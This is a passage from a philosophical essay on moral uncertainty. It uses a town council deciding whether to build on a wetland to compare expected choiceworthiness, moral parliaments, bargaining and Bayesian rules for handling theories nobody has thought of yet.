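But this result depends on assuming that no unlisted theory has more at stake than Theory 1. Theory 3 is unlisted and has 30 points at stake in the same units. MacAskill and colleagues designed the method for theories that share no scale with the others, but many missing theories probably do share one. For example, a refinement of Theory 1 might put the same value on houses and also take snails into account. Tarsney raised a similar objection to MacAskill and colleagues about theories that agree on the value of pleasure but disagree on whether beauty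 has value. Baker rejects equal variance more generally, because it makes MEC insensitive to how much is at stake, and sensitivity to stakes was the main reason to prefer MEC to following one's favorite theory.

### A range instead of a number

The method of filling gaps gives no verdict when any value is allowed, but it can give one if the council can limit the values. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) defends this approach for a related problem, that of people who want to do the most good for everyone, anywhere and at any time, but are unaware of much of what their actions might cause. He argues that any single expected value for such an action would be arbitrary, since nothing supports that figure over many others. They should instead use a range, and prefer one action to another only if it does better on every plausible way of filling in the details. He thinks no action passes this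 test, so impartial altruism never gives anyone a reason to prefer one action to another.

His problem is about unknown consequences, but the council can use the same rule for unknown theories. Suppose it judges that building's lead on the unlisted theories could be anything from −30, the figure for Theory 3, to 30. At a credence of 20 percent in the catch-all, building's overall lead could be as low as 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 30 = −2.8 or as high as 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2. Building wins on only some of these values, so there is no verdict. At a credence of 5 percent, the lead runs from 2.3 to 5.3, and the council should build.

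In general, building wins on every value in the range if *q* is below *D* / (*D* + *M*), where *D* is still building's lead on the listed theories and *M* is the most by which the unlisted theories could oppose it. When *M* is 30, this limit is 12 percent, the same as the tipping point for Theory 3 alone, because in the worst case for building, Theory 3 or something equally opposed has all the credence in the catch-all.

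The top of the range doesn't affect the limit, which would still be 12 percent if the council raised the top from 30 to 3,000. If the range includes zero, B can never win outright, because at zero the result depends only on the listed theories, which favor A. Such a range can remove the council's reason to build without giving it a reason to leave the land alone.

The same method can handle a vague credence, because the highest credence determines whether there is a verdict. If the council can say only that its credence in the catch-all is between 5 and 20 percent, the lead still runs from −2.8 to 9.2. Ross's argument also helps. If the council gives nihilism half of a 20 percent catch-all, only 10 percent remains for theories that could oppose building. The lead then runs from 3.2 − 3 = 0.2 to 3.2 + 3 = 6.2, and the council should build.

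The council has to calculate building's lead over leaving at each value in the range, rather than compare separate ranges for the two options. Suppose the unlisted theories could give the options any score from −30 to 30, but always the same score to both. With 20 percent credence in those theories, building's total would run from −1.2 to 10.8 and leaving's from −4.4 to 7.6. These ranges overlap, but building would be ahead by 3.2 at every value.

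DiGiovanni's critics ask why the council shouldn't use the middle of its range, 0, which would give building a lead of 3.2. Using it would assume that the unknown reasons cancel out, and the council adopted the range because it had no good argument for that assumption.

A harder objection is that the ends of a range are no easier to justify than a single number. At a credence of 10 percent, building leads by at least 0.6 if the range goes down to −30, but could trail by as much as 0.4 if it goes down to −40. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, objects similarly that it is unclear where people stop understanding a decision well enough to trust their best guess. DiGiovanni answers that they should suspend judgment when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the details. This settles cases far from that limit but not those near it, where the council would need to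 know whether −40 is arbitrary or reasonable.

### Why a small extra reason doesn't break the deadlock

When there is no verdict between two options, a further reason may not decide between them, as it would if they were exactly equal. Suppose the government offers the town a grant for building, worth 1 point on every theory. At a credence of 20 percent, building's lead now runs from −1.8 to 10.2, so building still wins on some values of the catch-all and loses on others. The grant would have to be worth more than 2.8 points to decide in favor of building, and a reason to leave the land alone would have to be worth more than 9.2 points to decide against it.

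This insensitivity to small reasons can look irrational. Building with the grant is better than building without it. But a council that plans to build with the grant could switch to leaving the land alone, since neither option is better than the other, and later switch to building without the grant for the same reason. It would then have lost a point and gained nothing. Johan Gustafsson has used cases like this to argue that rational people never have such gaps in their preferences.

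DiGiovanni replies that the argument depends on the assumption that a person making a sequence of choices should consider only the options still open to her, never those she has given up. He finds this much less plausible than his own premises. A council that remembers turning down the grant can see where the last switch would leave it and refuse to switch. This reply seems fair, but it means that what the council should do may depend on what it has already turned down, which is a real drawback of using ranges.

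### Planning for the worst

The council could also choose to build only if building leads even at the worst value in the range. It would then build at a credence of 5 percent, where the lowest lead is 2.3, and leave the land alone at 20 percent, where the lowest lead is −2.8. This rule is most attractive when one option would do something that can't be undone, such as wiping out a species.

However, this works only if the council has a default. Here the default is to leave the land alone, and building needs justification. A council that saw housing people as its default duty would ask whether leaving the land alone beats building even on the value least favorable to leaving it alone. It doesn't, because leaving the land alone could be worse than building by 9.2, so that council would build.

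One can't find the default by comparing the options' lowest totals. Suppose the unlisted theories have 20 percent credence and give leaving a score of 0 and building anything from −30 to 30. The lowest totals are then −1.2 for building and 1.6 for leaving, so leaving wins. If they instead give building 0 and leaving anything from −30 to 30, the lowest totals are 4.8 for building and −4.4 for leaving, so building wins. In both cases, building's lead over leaving under the unlisted theories ranges from −30 to 30, and only the choice of zero has changed. That choice doesn't affect MEC's ranking because it doesn't describe anything real.

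Comparing the largest possible loss from each choice avoids the need for a default. Building could be at most 2.8 worse than leaving, and leaving could be at most 9.2 worse than building, so the council should build. But when the range extends equally far in both directions, the unknown theories never change the decision, because this version always favors the same option as the listed theories.

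The rule also depends on the range having a lower bound. If nothing limits how strongly an unlisted theory could count against building, the worst lead is negative at any credence above zero. The council can't rule out a theory with stakes high enough to do this, because it doesn't know what the unlisted theories are, so a town that followed this rule with leaving as its default would never build anywhere.

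MEC has a version of this problem even without a catch-all. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99, and has 1 percent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so MEC forbids the lie. Worse, everyone should also have some credence in a theory on which *not* saving the lives is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and this "simply breaks MEC".

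Their main reply is that the same thing happens with ordinary risk, since nobody can be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. They say that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it in ethics too. Baker doubts this. The usual remedy is to cap how much value anything can have. But on some forms of utilitarianism every additional happy life adds as much value as the last, and a person with any credence in such a theory can't cap the value it assigns. A catch-all makes this worse because it also includes uncapped theories that nobody has thought of.

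MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that Doug could treat his two theories as agreeing about how bad it is to lie, rather than about how good it is to save a life. Saving lives would then count for almost nothing on the absolute theory and for far more than the lie on utilitarianism. If Doug gives even a little credence to this way of comparing the theories, MEC recommends lying. But he can compare them this way only because he knows what the absolute theory forbids. The council doesn't know what the unlisted theories forbid, so it can't look for a value that they share with Theory 1.

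One could set a limit on how much any unlisted theory has at stake. But at a credence of 20 percent in the catch-all, the decision would then depend only on whether that limit was above or below 16.

### Leaving the catch-all out

Finally, the council could act on Theories 1 and 2 and ignore the rest. DiGiovanni describes a common argument for ignoring unawareness, which is that if we are clueless, nothing we do matters, so we may as well act as if we aren't. The council could say that it gains by following its two theories if they are a good guide and loses nothing if they aren't.

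This argument has the same form as Ross's argument about nihilism, but it fails for the catch-all. Ross loses nothing by sending the trolley left if nihilism is true, whereas the stakes are unknown if an unlisted theory is true, and the council may lose a great deal by building.

Others argue that people always have to choose something, so any two options must be comparable. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't show that there is a reason to choose one option over the other.

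On a more careful version of the proposal, people should bracket what they can't weigh and act on the rest. The difficulty is deciding what to bracket. Suppose the council's credence in the catch-all is 40 percent. If it thinks it can't weigh any of the catch-all, it brackets all of it and builds. But it might think it can weigh half of it, the theories that value living things other than people, and estimate that these favor leaving the land alone by 20 points. If it brackets only the other half, leaving the land alone comes out ahead by 0.2 × 20 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 points, so the council doesn't build. Both choices follow the proposal, because in each case the council brackets only what it thinks it can't weigh.

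The strongest argument for ignoring the catch-all is that people seem to do so all the time without going wrong. Richard Ngo has objected to DiGiovanni that ordinary decisions also involve unforeseen effects and imprecise models, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that we understand ordinary decisions much better and have a better record with them. The council can make a similar reply using the limit on *q*. If the listed theories favored building by 400 instead of 4, and the range still went down to −30, the council should build at any credence in the catch-all below 93 percent. People can usually ignore unknown theories when they see a child drowning, because the known reasons to help are so strong.

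The council's reasons are much weaker in the wetland case, and the four responses do not all lead to the same choice. The table assumes that leaving the land alone is the default for the worst-case rule.

| Response | Credence 5%, range −30 to 30 | Credence 20%, range −30 to 30 | Credence 5%, no limit on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the value as undefined | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
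| Use the range | Build (lead 2.3 to 5.3) | No verdict (−2.8 to 9.2) | No verdict |
| Plan for the worst | Build (2.3) | Leave (−2.8) | Leave |
| Leave the catch-all out | Build (4) | Build (4) | Build (4) |

If the range includes zero and settles which option is better, that option is also the one the listed theories favor. Leaving out the catch-all therefore makes a difference only when the range doesn't settle the matter, and the council still has to act in those cases.

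DiGiovanni suggests that people who can't tell which action does the most good should turn to other values, such as honesty and compassion. This is good advice for his readers, who are unsure about consequences. The council is unsure about morality as a whole, so any value it might turn to is either already on its list, with a credence and a score, or one it hasn't thought of. It could hold a vote among the residents or look for a plan that lets it change course later, but its uncertainty already covers any moral reason it could find.

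If the council builds at a credence of 20 percent, it isn't acting against the balance of reasons, because there is no such balance. But it can't say that MEC supported the decision. DiGiovanni thinks this honesty has practical value, because people who admit they are acting for want of anything better will be more open to something better when it comes along. A council that reported a lead of 4 would have less reason to listen to someone who raised snails at the next meeting.

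## How do parliaments, bargaining and voting treat a missing theory?

MEC can't use the catch-all unless the council assigns a number to what is at stake under theories it can't describe. Several rival methods don't need that number. If theories have votes instead of scores, the council has to know which option a missing theory favors, but not how strongly.

The best known of these rivals is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) offered as a rough metaphor in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90 percent credence in egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, and 10 percent in utilitarianism. She would live mostly selfishly. But the utilitarian delegates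 could give way on most questions in return for winning the one they think most important, so she might donate part of her income to research on threats to human survival.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. Before each vote, the delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, or suggest a compromise. Each then casts a single vote. Even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small parties, since any option with votes might win. To avoid acting on an option that hardly anyone supports, Newberry and Ord add a trick that Bostrom also used. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will settle the matter, but the option with the most votes wins.

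### The wetland vote

Suppose the council's parliament has 100 seats and the delegates vote without bargaining. Theory 1's 60 delegates vote to build (A) and Theory 2's 40 vote to leave the land alone, so A wins. If the council had known about Theory 3 and given it a quarter of the credence, Theories 1, 2 and 3 would have had 45, 30 and 25 seats. The delegates for Theories 2 and 3 would have outvoted Theory 1's by 55 to 45, and the snails would have survived. If Theory 3's delegates had abstained, A would have won by 45 to 30.

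With credence *q* in Theory 3, A gets a share of 0.6 × (1 − *q*) of the votes, which falls below half once *q* passes one sixth. This threshold is the same whether Theory 3 treats the loss of the snails as minor or catastrophic, but under MEC the threshold falls as the stakes rise. The two thresholds are equal when the stakes are 20, since 4/(4 + 20) is one sixth. At lower stakes, adding the missing theory reverses the vote at a lower credence than it reverses MEC's verdict, and at higher stakes the opposite is true.

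A vote therefore gives the council an answer in cases where MEC could not. Suppose its credence in the catch-all is 10 percent. Even if every unlisted theory counts against building, A wins by 54 to 46, and the council doesn't have to limit how much is at stake on those theories. When it planned for the worst under MEC without such a limit, it could never build. However, the vote ignores the stakes, so the council builds even if one of the unlisted theories is true and building is a disaster on it.

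If a lottery actually settles the matter, any credence in Theory 3 lowers the chance of building. A credence of a quarter lowers it from 60 to 45 percent, and a credence of 1 percent lowers it to 59.4 percent. Leaving out a theory that opposes building always raises the chance of building, but never by more than 60 percent of the theory's credence.

### Rules that limit or ignore stakes

My Favorite Theory is even less sensitive. The council follows Theory 1, the more probable of the two, and builds. Theory 3 would change this only if it became the favorite, which requires *q* > 0.6 × (1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed 37.5 percent.

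For theories with interval scales but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which rescales the theories to equal variance and adds up their credence-weighted scores. With only two options, every theory that prefers one of them ends up with the same gap between their scores, so the result matches a majority vote, including the threshold of one sixth.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep the scores but limit the influence of extreme ones. One of their rules ranks options by their median score across theories, weighted by credence. They prove that this rule, unlike MEC, is not fanatical. On the two listed theories, the median is 10 for building and 0 for leaving. If Theory 3 has a quarter of the credence, building's median drops to 0 and the options tie. The options would still tie if Theory 3 scored building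 at −30 million. But the rule depends on each theory's zero point, so it requires more comparability between theories than MEC does.

| Method | Credence in Theory 3 that changes the result | Do the stakes on Theory 3 matter? |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | 12% (stakes of 30), 1% (stakes of 396) | Yes |
| Majority vote, or variance voting with two options | 17% | No |
| Highest middle score | 17% (produces a tie) | Only whether building scores below 10 |
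| My Favorite Theory | 37.5% | No |
| Proportional chances with a real lottery | Any credence shifts the odds | No |

Ignoring stakes can lead to worse choices even when no theory is missing. In Gustafsson (2022), *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, a person finds two theories equally likely and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to (say) 60 percent, though she can't tell which. She will then choose between a safe option that scores 4 on both theories and a risky one that scores 5 on the theory the argument favored and 1 on the other. My Favorite Theory tells her to take the risky option whichever theory the argument favors. But whichever theory is true, the argument has only a 60 percent chance of favoring it, so her expected score on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. She can see in advance that always taking the safe option would give her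 a higher expected score on both theories. Gustafsson, who had earlier defended My Favorite Theory, concludes that people should reject it, and he shows that variance normalization has the same problem.

### How many theories is one theory?

Splitting one theory into two can reverse what My Favorite Theory recommends, as it did for Sophie. If the council divided its credence in Theory 1 equally between a version that favors flats and one that favors cottages, Theory 2 would become its favorite, and My Favorite Theory would recommend leaving the land alone.

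In a parliament this matters less because, as Newberry and Ord point out, delegates vote as individuals. Sixty delegates who want housing cast 60 votes whether they belong to one party or two. But if the ballot lists flats, cottages and leaving the land alone, the 60 split evenly between flats and cottages, and leaving the land alone gets the most votes, with 40. The 60 could prevent this by agreeing on one kind of housing, so the result depends on whether they bargain first.

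Gustafsson answers the objection with a strict rule for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice in which they recommend different things. Flats and cottages then belong to separate theories, and the council should indeed leave the land alone. This puts theories that come in many versions at a disadvantage, which Gustafsson thinks may be fair, since needing an arbitrary detail filled in makes a theory less plausible.

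Suppose the council has 40 percent credence in the catch-all, 36 percent in Theory 1 and 24 percent in Theory 2. If the catch-all counts as one theory, it is the council's favorite, but it recommends nothing. Gustafsson's rule counts it as many theories, because the unlisted theories disagree with one another. Each of them may have very little credence, in which case Theory 1 is again the favorite. It would remain so even if the council were 90 percent sure that the truth was not on its list, as long as no unlisted theory had more than the 6 percent left for Theory 1.

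### Deals between delegates

Voting is only half of Bostrom's proposal, since his delegates also bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, work out what would happen if they did nothing else. Their method starts from a disagreement point, which is what each theory's representative gets if there is no deal. The council then chooses the option, or the lottery over options, for which the following product is largest:

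Π [CW_T(*a*) − *d*_T]^P(T)

Here *d*_T is the score of the disagreement point on theory T. The rule raises each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of the theory's credence, then multiplies the results together. It needs no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying one theory's scores by 4 multiplies the product for every option by the same amount. Splitting a theory with credence 0.6 into two identical copies with credence 0.3 each also leaves the product unchanged, since *x*^0.3 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.6.

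The right disagreement point is much less clear, since theories don't literally bargain and nothing would happen if they failed to agree. One candidate is a lottery in which each representative has a chance, equal to her theory's credence, of deciding alone. Another is the worst available score on every theory. With only options A and B, both give a 60 percent chance of building. If Theory 3 has a quarter of the credence, the chance is 45 percent, as in a proportional lottery.

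In Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, each theory's representative owns a share of the person's money and time in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The representative may spend this share as the theory recommends or trade with the others. If the council had £1 million to divide between houses and the upkeep of the wetland, £600,000 would go to houses. If Theory 3 were included with a credence of a quarter, houses would get £450,000. The representative of a theory with 1 percent of the credence would control £10,000 however much was at stake under that theory, because Lloyd denies that stakes can be compared across theories. When a choice can't be divided, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead of money, and the representatives may sign contracts before the draw.

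Contracts between the representatives of different theories can prevent waste. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe a donor torn between total utilitarianism, on which more happy people are better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If each theory's representative spent half of the donor's money, one on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, the two gifts would cancel out. Both representatives would rather buy malaria nets, so they agree to spend everything on those.

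Both representatives gain from this deal, but neither represents a theory the donor hasn't thought of. Suppose the town considers two more plans for the wetland. Plan C builds on all of it and pays part of the proceeds into a fund for later generations. Plan D builds only on the dry ground and spares the pond where the snails live.

| Plan | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 10 | 0 | −30 |
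| B: leave | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C: build, with a fund | 8 | 4 | −30 |
| D: build on dry ground only | 7 | 4.5 | 0 |

If only Theories 1 and 2 have representatives and they make no deal, a lottery gives a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B, which is worth 6 on Theory 1 and 2 on Theory 2. Plan C is worth 8 and 4, so both representatives prefer it, and it also has the largest product in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula. But the disagreement between the two theories had partly protected the snails, which neither theory values. The lottery gives the snails a 40 percent chance and the deal gives them none, so the expected result on Theory 3 falls from −18 to −30.

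If Theory 3 has a quarter of the credence, its representative won't accept plan C, because the lottery is worth −13.5 to her. The lottery is worth only 4.5 on Theory 1 and 2.75 on Theory 2, so all three representatives gain from plan D, and the formula selects it.

Whether a much smaller share would help depends on the rules. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rules, no party has to accept less than the disagreement point. Even with 1 percent credence in Theory 3, its representative could block a definite agreement on plan C, which is worth −30 to her, because she could expect about −17.8 from the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead let any two representatives sign a contract that benefits them both. The other two could then agree on plan C without her, and she would have only a 1 percent chance of stopping them. So the difference between a theory with a little credence and one nobody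 has thought of is large under unanimous bargaining but small in a market.

Bargaining also lets the stakes matter when delegates can trade votes across decisions. If Theory 3 had 10 of the 100 seats, A would win the wetland vote by 54 to 46. But its delegates could offer their votes on roads and schools to a few of Theory 1's delegates in return for help on the wetland. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a serious fault in this, because the right choice then depends on how many decisions one considers together. In their example, two equally probable theories disagree about two issues, and each has much more at stake on a different one. Under the formula, a person who takes the issues separately should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should follow each theory on the issue where it has more at stake. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer a version of MEC.

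### A delegate for unknown theories

The council could reserve seats for theories it hasn't thought of, but it's unclear what their delegates should do, since they have no instructions. If the council's credence in the catch-all is 25 percent, these delegates hold 25 of the 100 seats.

If the missing theory's delegates abstain, A wins by 45 to 30, just as it would if they had no seats. The council could see from the empty seats how much of its credence was not represented in the vote, but those seats wouldn't change the result.

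If each of the 25 catch-all delegates tosses a coin, about half vote each way, and A fails to win outright only about once in 500 times. If they toss one coin and all vote the same way, B wins half the time. Neither seems a sensible way to represent ignorance, but the difference shows that the result depends on how many of these delegates support A. A gets at least half of the council's votes if 5 of the 25 support it, so the council has to judge whether theories that favor A make up at least a fifth of the catch-all. This is still hard to judge, and the relevant evidence is the same as for the value of the catch-all, such as the record of new moral views that extended concern to neglected beings. But it is easier than estimating the average stakes on theories the council can't describe, and it doesn't depend on units.

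The delegates could also ask for a year's delay to look for theories the council had missed. Theory 1's delegates would rather wait than give up the houses, and Theory 2's would rather wait than see them built. In a vote between two options, delay therefore beats building by 55 to 45 and beats leaving the land alone by 70 to 30. But if all three options are on one ballot and nobody bargains, building gets 45 votes, leaving gets 30 and delay gets 25, so the council builds. Newberry and Ord concede a related weakness of parliaments. With three equally probable theories, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so the result can depend on which pair comes up for a vote.

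After the year, the catch-all would still have some credence, and its delegates could ask for another delay. If they always did, the council would in effect leave the land alone, and the people who need houses would not get them. A limit of one delay per decision would prevent this, but a one-year search might easily miss Theory 3.

A veto would be the most powerful tool, because even a delegate with one seat could stop the building and save the snails, whatever the council's credence in the catch-all. But leaving the land alone may be a grave wrong on some other unlisted theory, and then she would have to veto that too. The council could let her veto only what it can't undo. The best argument for this is that a town that still has its wetland can act on a better theory later. But the town also can't give families back the years they spent without homes, so it still has to decide which permanent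 losses matter most.

Lloyd's approach suggests another role for the representative of the unknown theories when the council is dividing money. She could save her quarter of the £1 million until someone finds a theory worth spending it on. She wouldn't need to know what any unlisted theory recommends, or to block the other representatives. But saving would do little for the snails if the other representatives spent their shares on draining the pond.

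Existing models have no member that represents a missing theory. Newberry and Ord give delegates to the theories in which a person has credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt require numerical scores for every party to the bargain, and Szabo and colleagues require the credences in a fixed set of theories to sum to 1. The Moral Parliament Tool, built by the research organization Rethink Priorities, lets people divide a charitable budget by setting their credences in various worldviews and choosing among several decision procedures. Each delegate stands for a worldview with definite commitments, such as a moral theory and an attitude to risk. A user can add a worldview but has to specify what it values. She could add one that gives great weight to wild species and see how the budget changes, but this would test only one guess about what her list leaves out.

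## What should change when a new theory is discovered?

Suppose a biologist explains Theory 3, on which species matter in themselves, at the next council meeting. The council can now describe the missing theory and score both options on it. It still has to decide how much credence the theory deserves, which old credences should shrink to make room, and whether its old scores are still right.

### Two ways a list can grow

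Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth, similar to de Canson's lateral and internal kinds. Expansion adds a possibility that is incompatible with the old ones, and refinement divides the old ones. Someone deciding whether to rent or buy an apartment may have considered only whether her rent will rise. She expands her possibilities if she realizes that her landlord might sell, and refines them if she realizes that interest rates also matter.

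Learning of Theory 3 is an expansion, because it can't be true if Theory 1 or Theory 2 is. The council would refine its list if it noticed that Theory 2 leaves something open, such as whether someone who holds land in trust for later generations must keep it as it is or may build whatever those generations would want. It would then only have to divide its 0.4 credence in Theory 2 between the two versions. In an expansion, the new theory's credence has to come from somewhere else.

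### Keeping the old ratios

The tipping-point calculations took it from the old theories in proportion, which is Karni and Vierø's rule of reverse Bayesianism. Let P be a person's credences before her awareness grows and P⁺ her credences afterwards. For any two incompatible claims X and Y that she had already considered and given some credence,

P⁺(X) / P⁺(Y) = P(X) / P(Y)

If the council gives Theory 3 a credence of 0.25, its credences in the other two theories become 0.45 and 0.30. Building now scores 0.45 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = −3, and leaving the land alone scores 0.30 × 5 = 1.5. Option A led by 4 before Theory 3 was added, and it now trails by 4.5.

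The rule is Bayes's rule in reverse. If the council later became certain that Theory 3 was false, Bayes's rule would return the other theories to 0.6 and 0.4. The argument for both rules is that learning something should change only the beliefs it bears on. Hearing about snails seems to have no bearing on whether Theory 1 is more plausible than Theory 2, so the council should keep the ratio between their credences the same. The reverse rule doesn't determine how much credence Theory 3 should get, so the council has to decide that by considering the theory itself.

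### When the old ratio should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can break this rule without being irrational. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered Einstein's special theory of relativity, but they could consider whether someone moving quickly would measure a different speed of light. Einstein's theory implies that she would not. Physicists who came to accept it rightly increased their confidence that the measured speed is always the same relative to their confidence that it varies.

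The council's credences in the verdicts also change. Before it heard of Theory 3, it had a credence of 0.6 that the town ought to build and 0.4 that it ought to leave the land alone. Afterwards these are 0.45 and 0.55 (0.30 from Theory 2 plus 0.25 from Theory 3). The ratio of its credences in the first two theories can stay the same only if the ratio of its credences in the two verdicts changes, so the rule can't hold for both pairs.

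A defender could apply the rule only to the theories themselves, but another example from Steele and Stefánsson causes trouble for this reply. A man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair rather than just a warm friendship. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which hadn't occurred to him. He should now think an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, because he has an innocent explanation for what he saw.

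A new moral theory can do the same to the evidence for an old one. Suppose the council members have always felt uneasy about draining the wetland. Without this unease, they would have thought Theory 1 three times as likely as Theory 2. They thought they were worried about the town's future residents, and judged that they were twice as likely to feel this way if Theory 2 is true as if Theory 1 is. That reduced the odds to 3 to 2, giving them credences of 0.6 and 0.4. When the biologist explains Theory 3, they realize they had been worried about the snails. Neither old theory gives any weight to snails, so the unease no longer favors Theory 2 over Theory 1, and the odds should go back to 3 to 1.

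Correcting the ratio between the credences in Theories 1 and 2 can change the decision. If Theory 3 gets a credence of 0.15 and the council keeps the old ratio, building trails by 1.1 in expected choiceworthiness. If the council corrects the ratio, Theories 1 and 2 get about 0.64 and 0.21, and building leads by 0.8. Theory 3 counts against building, but discovering it also removes the council's main reason for believing the other theory that counts against building.

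The council noticed only because of the new theory that it had been wrong about what its evidence was, so it can change the odds between its old theories. Salmon's point that the odds between two theories don't depend on any third theory would rule out this change if the council had been right about how well each old theory fits its evidence.

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can also say that the council should have kept the old ratio when it first became aware of Theory 3, and then updated when it learned something about its own feelings. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply for their own examples, because nothing further happens in them to prompt the second step. The reply is more plausible for the council, since finding out what it was uneasy about is a separate discovery. However, the council needs to know what credences to end up with, and it would get them wrong if it only scaled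 down the old ones.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that, at least in ordinary cases, the ratio between the credences in two claims stays the same if the discovery favors neither. They don't present this as a substantive rule, since it nearly restates what it means for the discovery to be irrelevant. But it does imply that, for each reason behind its old credences, the council should ask whether the new theory explains that reason better.

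### Awareness Rigidity

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity. It requires a person's old credences to survive only on the assumption that things are as she used to think they must be. If T\* stands for that assumption, then for any old claim X

P⁺(X | T\*) = P(X)

For the council, T\* is "either Theory 1 or Theory 2 is true", which now has a credence of 0.75. Given T\*, the credence that the town ought to build is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, as before. So Awareness Rigidity allows the change in the council's verdicts that reverse Bayesianism forbids.

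Steele and Stefánsson reject this principle too, partly because of an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You believe that the tails side of every ten-pence coin shows a lion, so your credence that a fair one will land with a lion facing up is 0.5. You then realize that some show Stonehenge instead, so your credence in a lion should fall, perhaps to 0.25. "Heads or a lion" used to cover every possibility, so under Awareness Rigidity your credence in a lion, given heads or a lion, should still be 0.5. But it is now 0.25/(0.5 + 0.25), or one third.

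The same thing happens when the council notices that Theory 2 has two versions. It had assumed that the theory always requires leaving the land alone. If the council divides the 0.4 equally between the versions, and one of them permits and recommends building, its credence that the town ought to leave the land alone falls to 0.2. Its conditional credence in that claim, given that either Theory 1 is true or the town ought to leave the land alone, falls from 0.4 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

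Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether Awareness Rigidity can fail for a rational person in a pure expansion. The council's unease suggests that it can fail, since the council's credence in Theory 1, given that one of the two old theories is true, rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Someone who accepts the two-step reply would say that only the second step changed this credence.

### De Canson's alternative

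De Canson keeps the orthodox Bayesian view that there is no such thing as expansion. The council always had some credence in "neither theory is true", so hearing of Theory 3 only divides that possibility into more specific ones.

Suppose the council had credences of 0.45 in Theory 1, 0.30 in Theory 2 and 0.25 in the catch-all. It might now split the 0.25 into 0.10 for Theory 3 and 0.15 for theories that are still missing, leaving its credences in Theories 1 and 2 unchanged. If the biologist then gives good arguments for Theory 3, the council can update on them by Bayes's rule. This is simpler than having a different rule for each kind of growth.

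The drawback is that the council can give Theory 3 no more credence than it had reserved for the catch-all. If it had reserved only 0.10, building would still lead by 0.6 even if Theory 3 got all of it. If Theory 3 gets 0.25, building trails by 4.5. A council that finds Theory 3 more plausible than its old guess allows must either point to evidence it gained at the meeting or admit that it had reserved too little. Often it had reserved too little, and then it is revising its old credences rather than refining them.

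A council that was sure its two theories covered every possibility has no credence left over to divide when a new theory is discovered. De Canson replies that the council made a logical mistake by treating a claim that could be false as one that must be true. Orthodox Bayesianism has always had trouble with people who make such mistakes, and she sees no additional problem here. That is a fair defense of orthodox Bayesianism, but it doesn't help the council recover from its mistake.

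### A new theory can change the units

In ethics, a new theory can also change how the old ones compare. The council put Theories 1 and 2 on a common scale by rough judgment, since one values houses and the other values what later generations inherit. Suppose Theory 3 values both of these and species too. Its score of −30 for building combines 10 for the houses, −20 for the loss to later generations and −20 for the snails.

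If the council sets scales by the values that theories share, it can now use Theory 3 to put Theories 1 and 2 on a common scale. The houses are worth 10 on both Theory 1 and Theory 3, so those two are already in the same units. The loss to later generations is worth 5 on Theory 2 and 20 on Theory 3, so the council should multiply Theory 2's scores by 4. At credences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, building then trails by 9 rather than 4.5.

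The bridge matters even if Theory 3 is almost certainly false. At a credence of 1 percent, building leads by about 3.7 with the old units but trails by about 2.3 with the new ones. Nearly all of the change comes from the exchange rate rather than the chance that the snails matter.

An improbable theory probably should not have so much influence. Under another new theory, the loss to later generations might be half as important as the houses, which would put the multiplier back to 1. The council could treat each bridge as a hypothesis about the exchange rate and average over them. But theories that connect the same pair may be easy to invent, and the council would again have to decide which ones to take seriously.

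Rescaling also affects whether the council's choices are consistent with one another. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, apply a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to moral theories. If a person and all her theories satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and she never goes against a preference all the theories share, then her choices must maximize a weighted sum of the theories' scores. The weights must stay the same from one choice to the next until she gets new moral evidence, which changes them by Bayes's rule.

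The council's rescaling doesn't fit this pattern. It still thinks Theory 1 is one and a half times as probable as Theory 2, yet each point on Theory 2 counts for four times as much. If it approved houses on a meadow last year under the old weights, it may now think that decision was wrong, although it has no new evidence about either theory. Hänni and Popper assume a fixed list of theories, so their result doesn't show that the change is irrational, and the council had never had much reason to trust the exchange rate it corrected.

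### Can old intuitions support a new theory?

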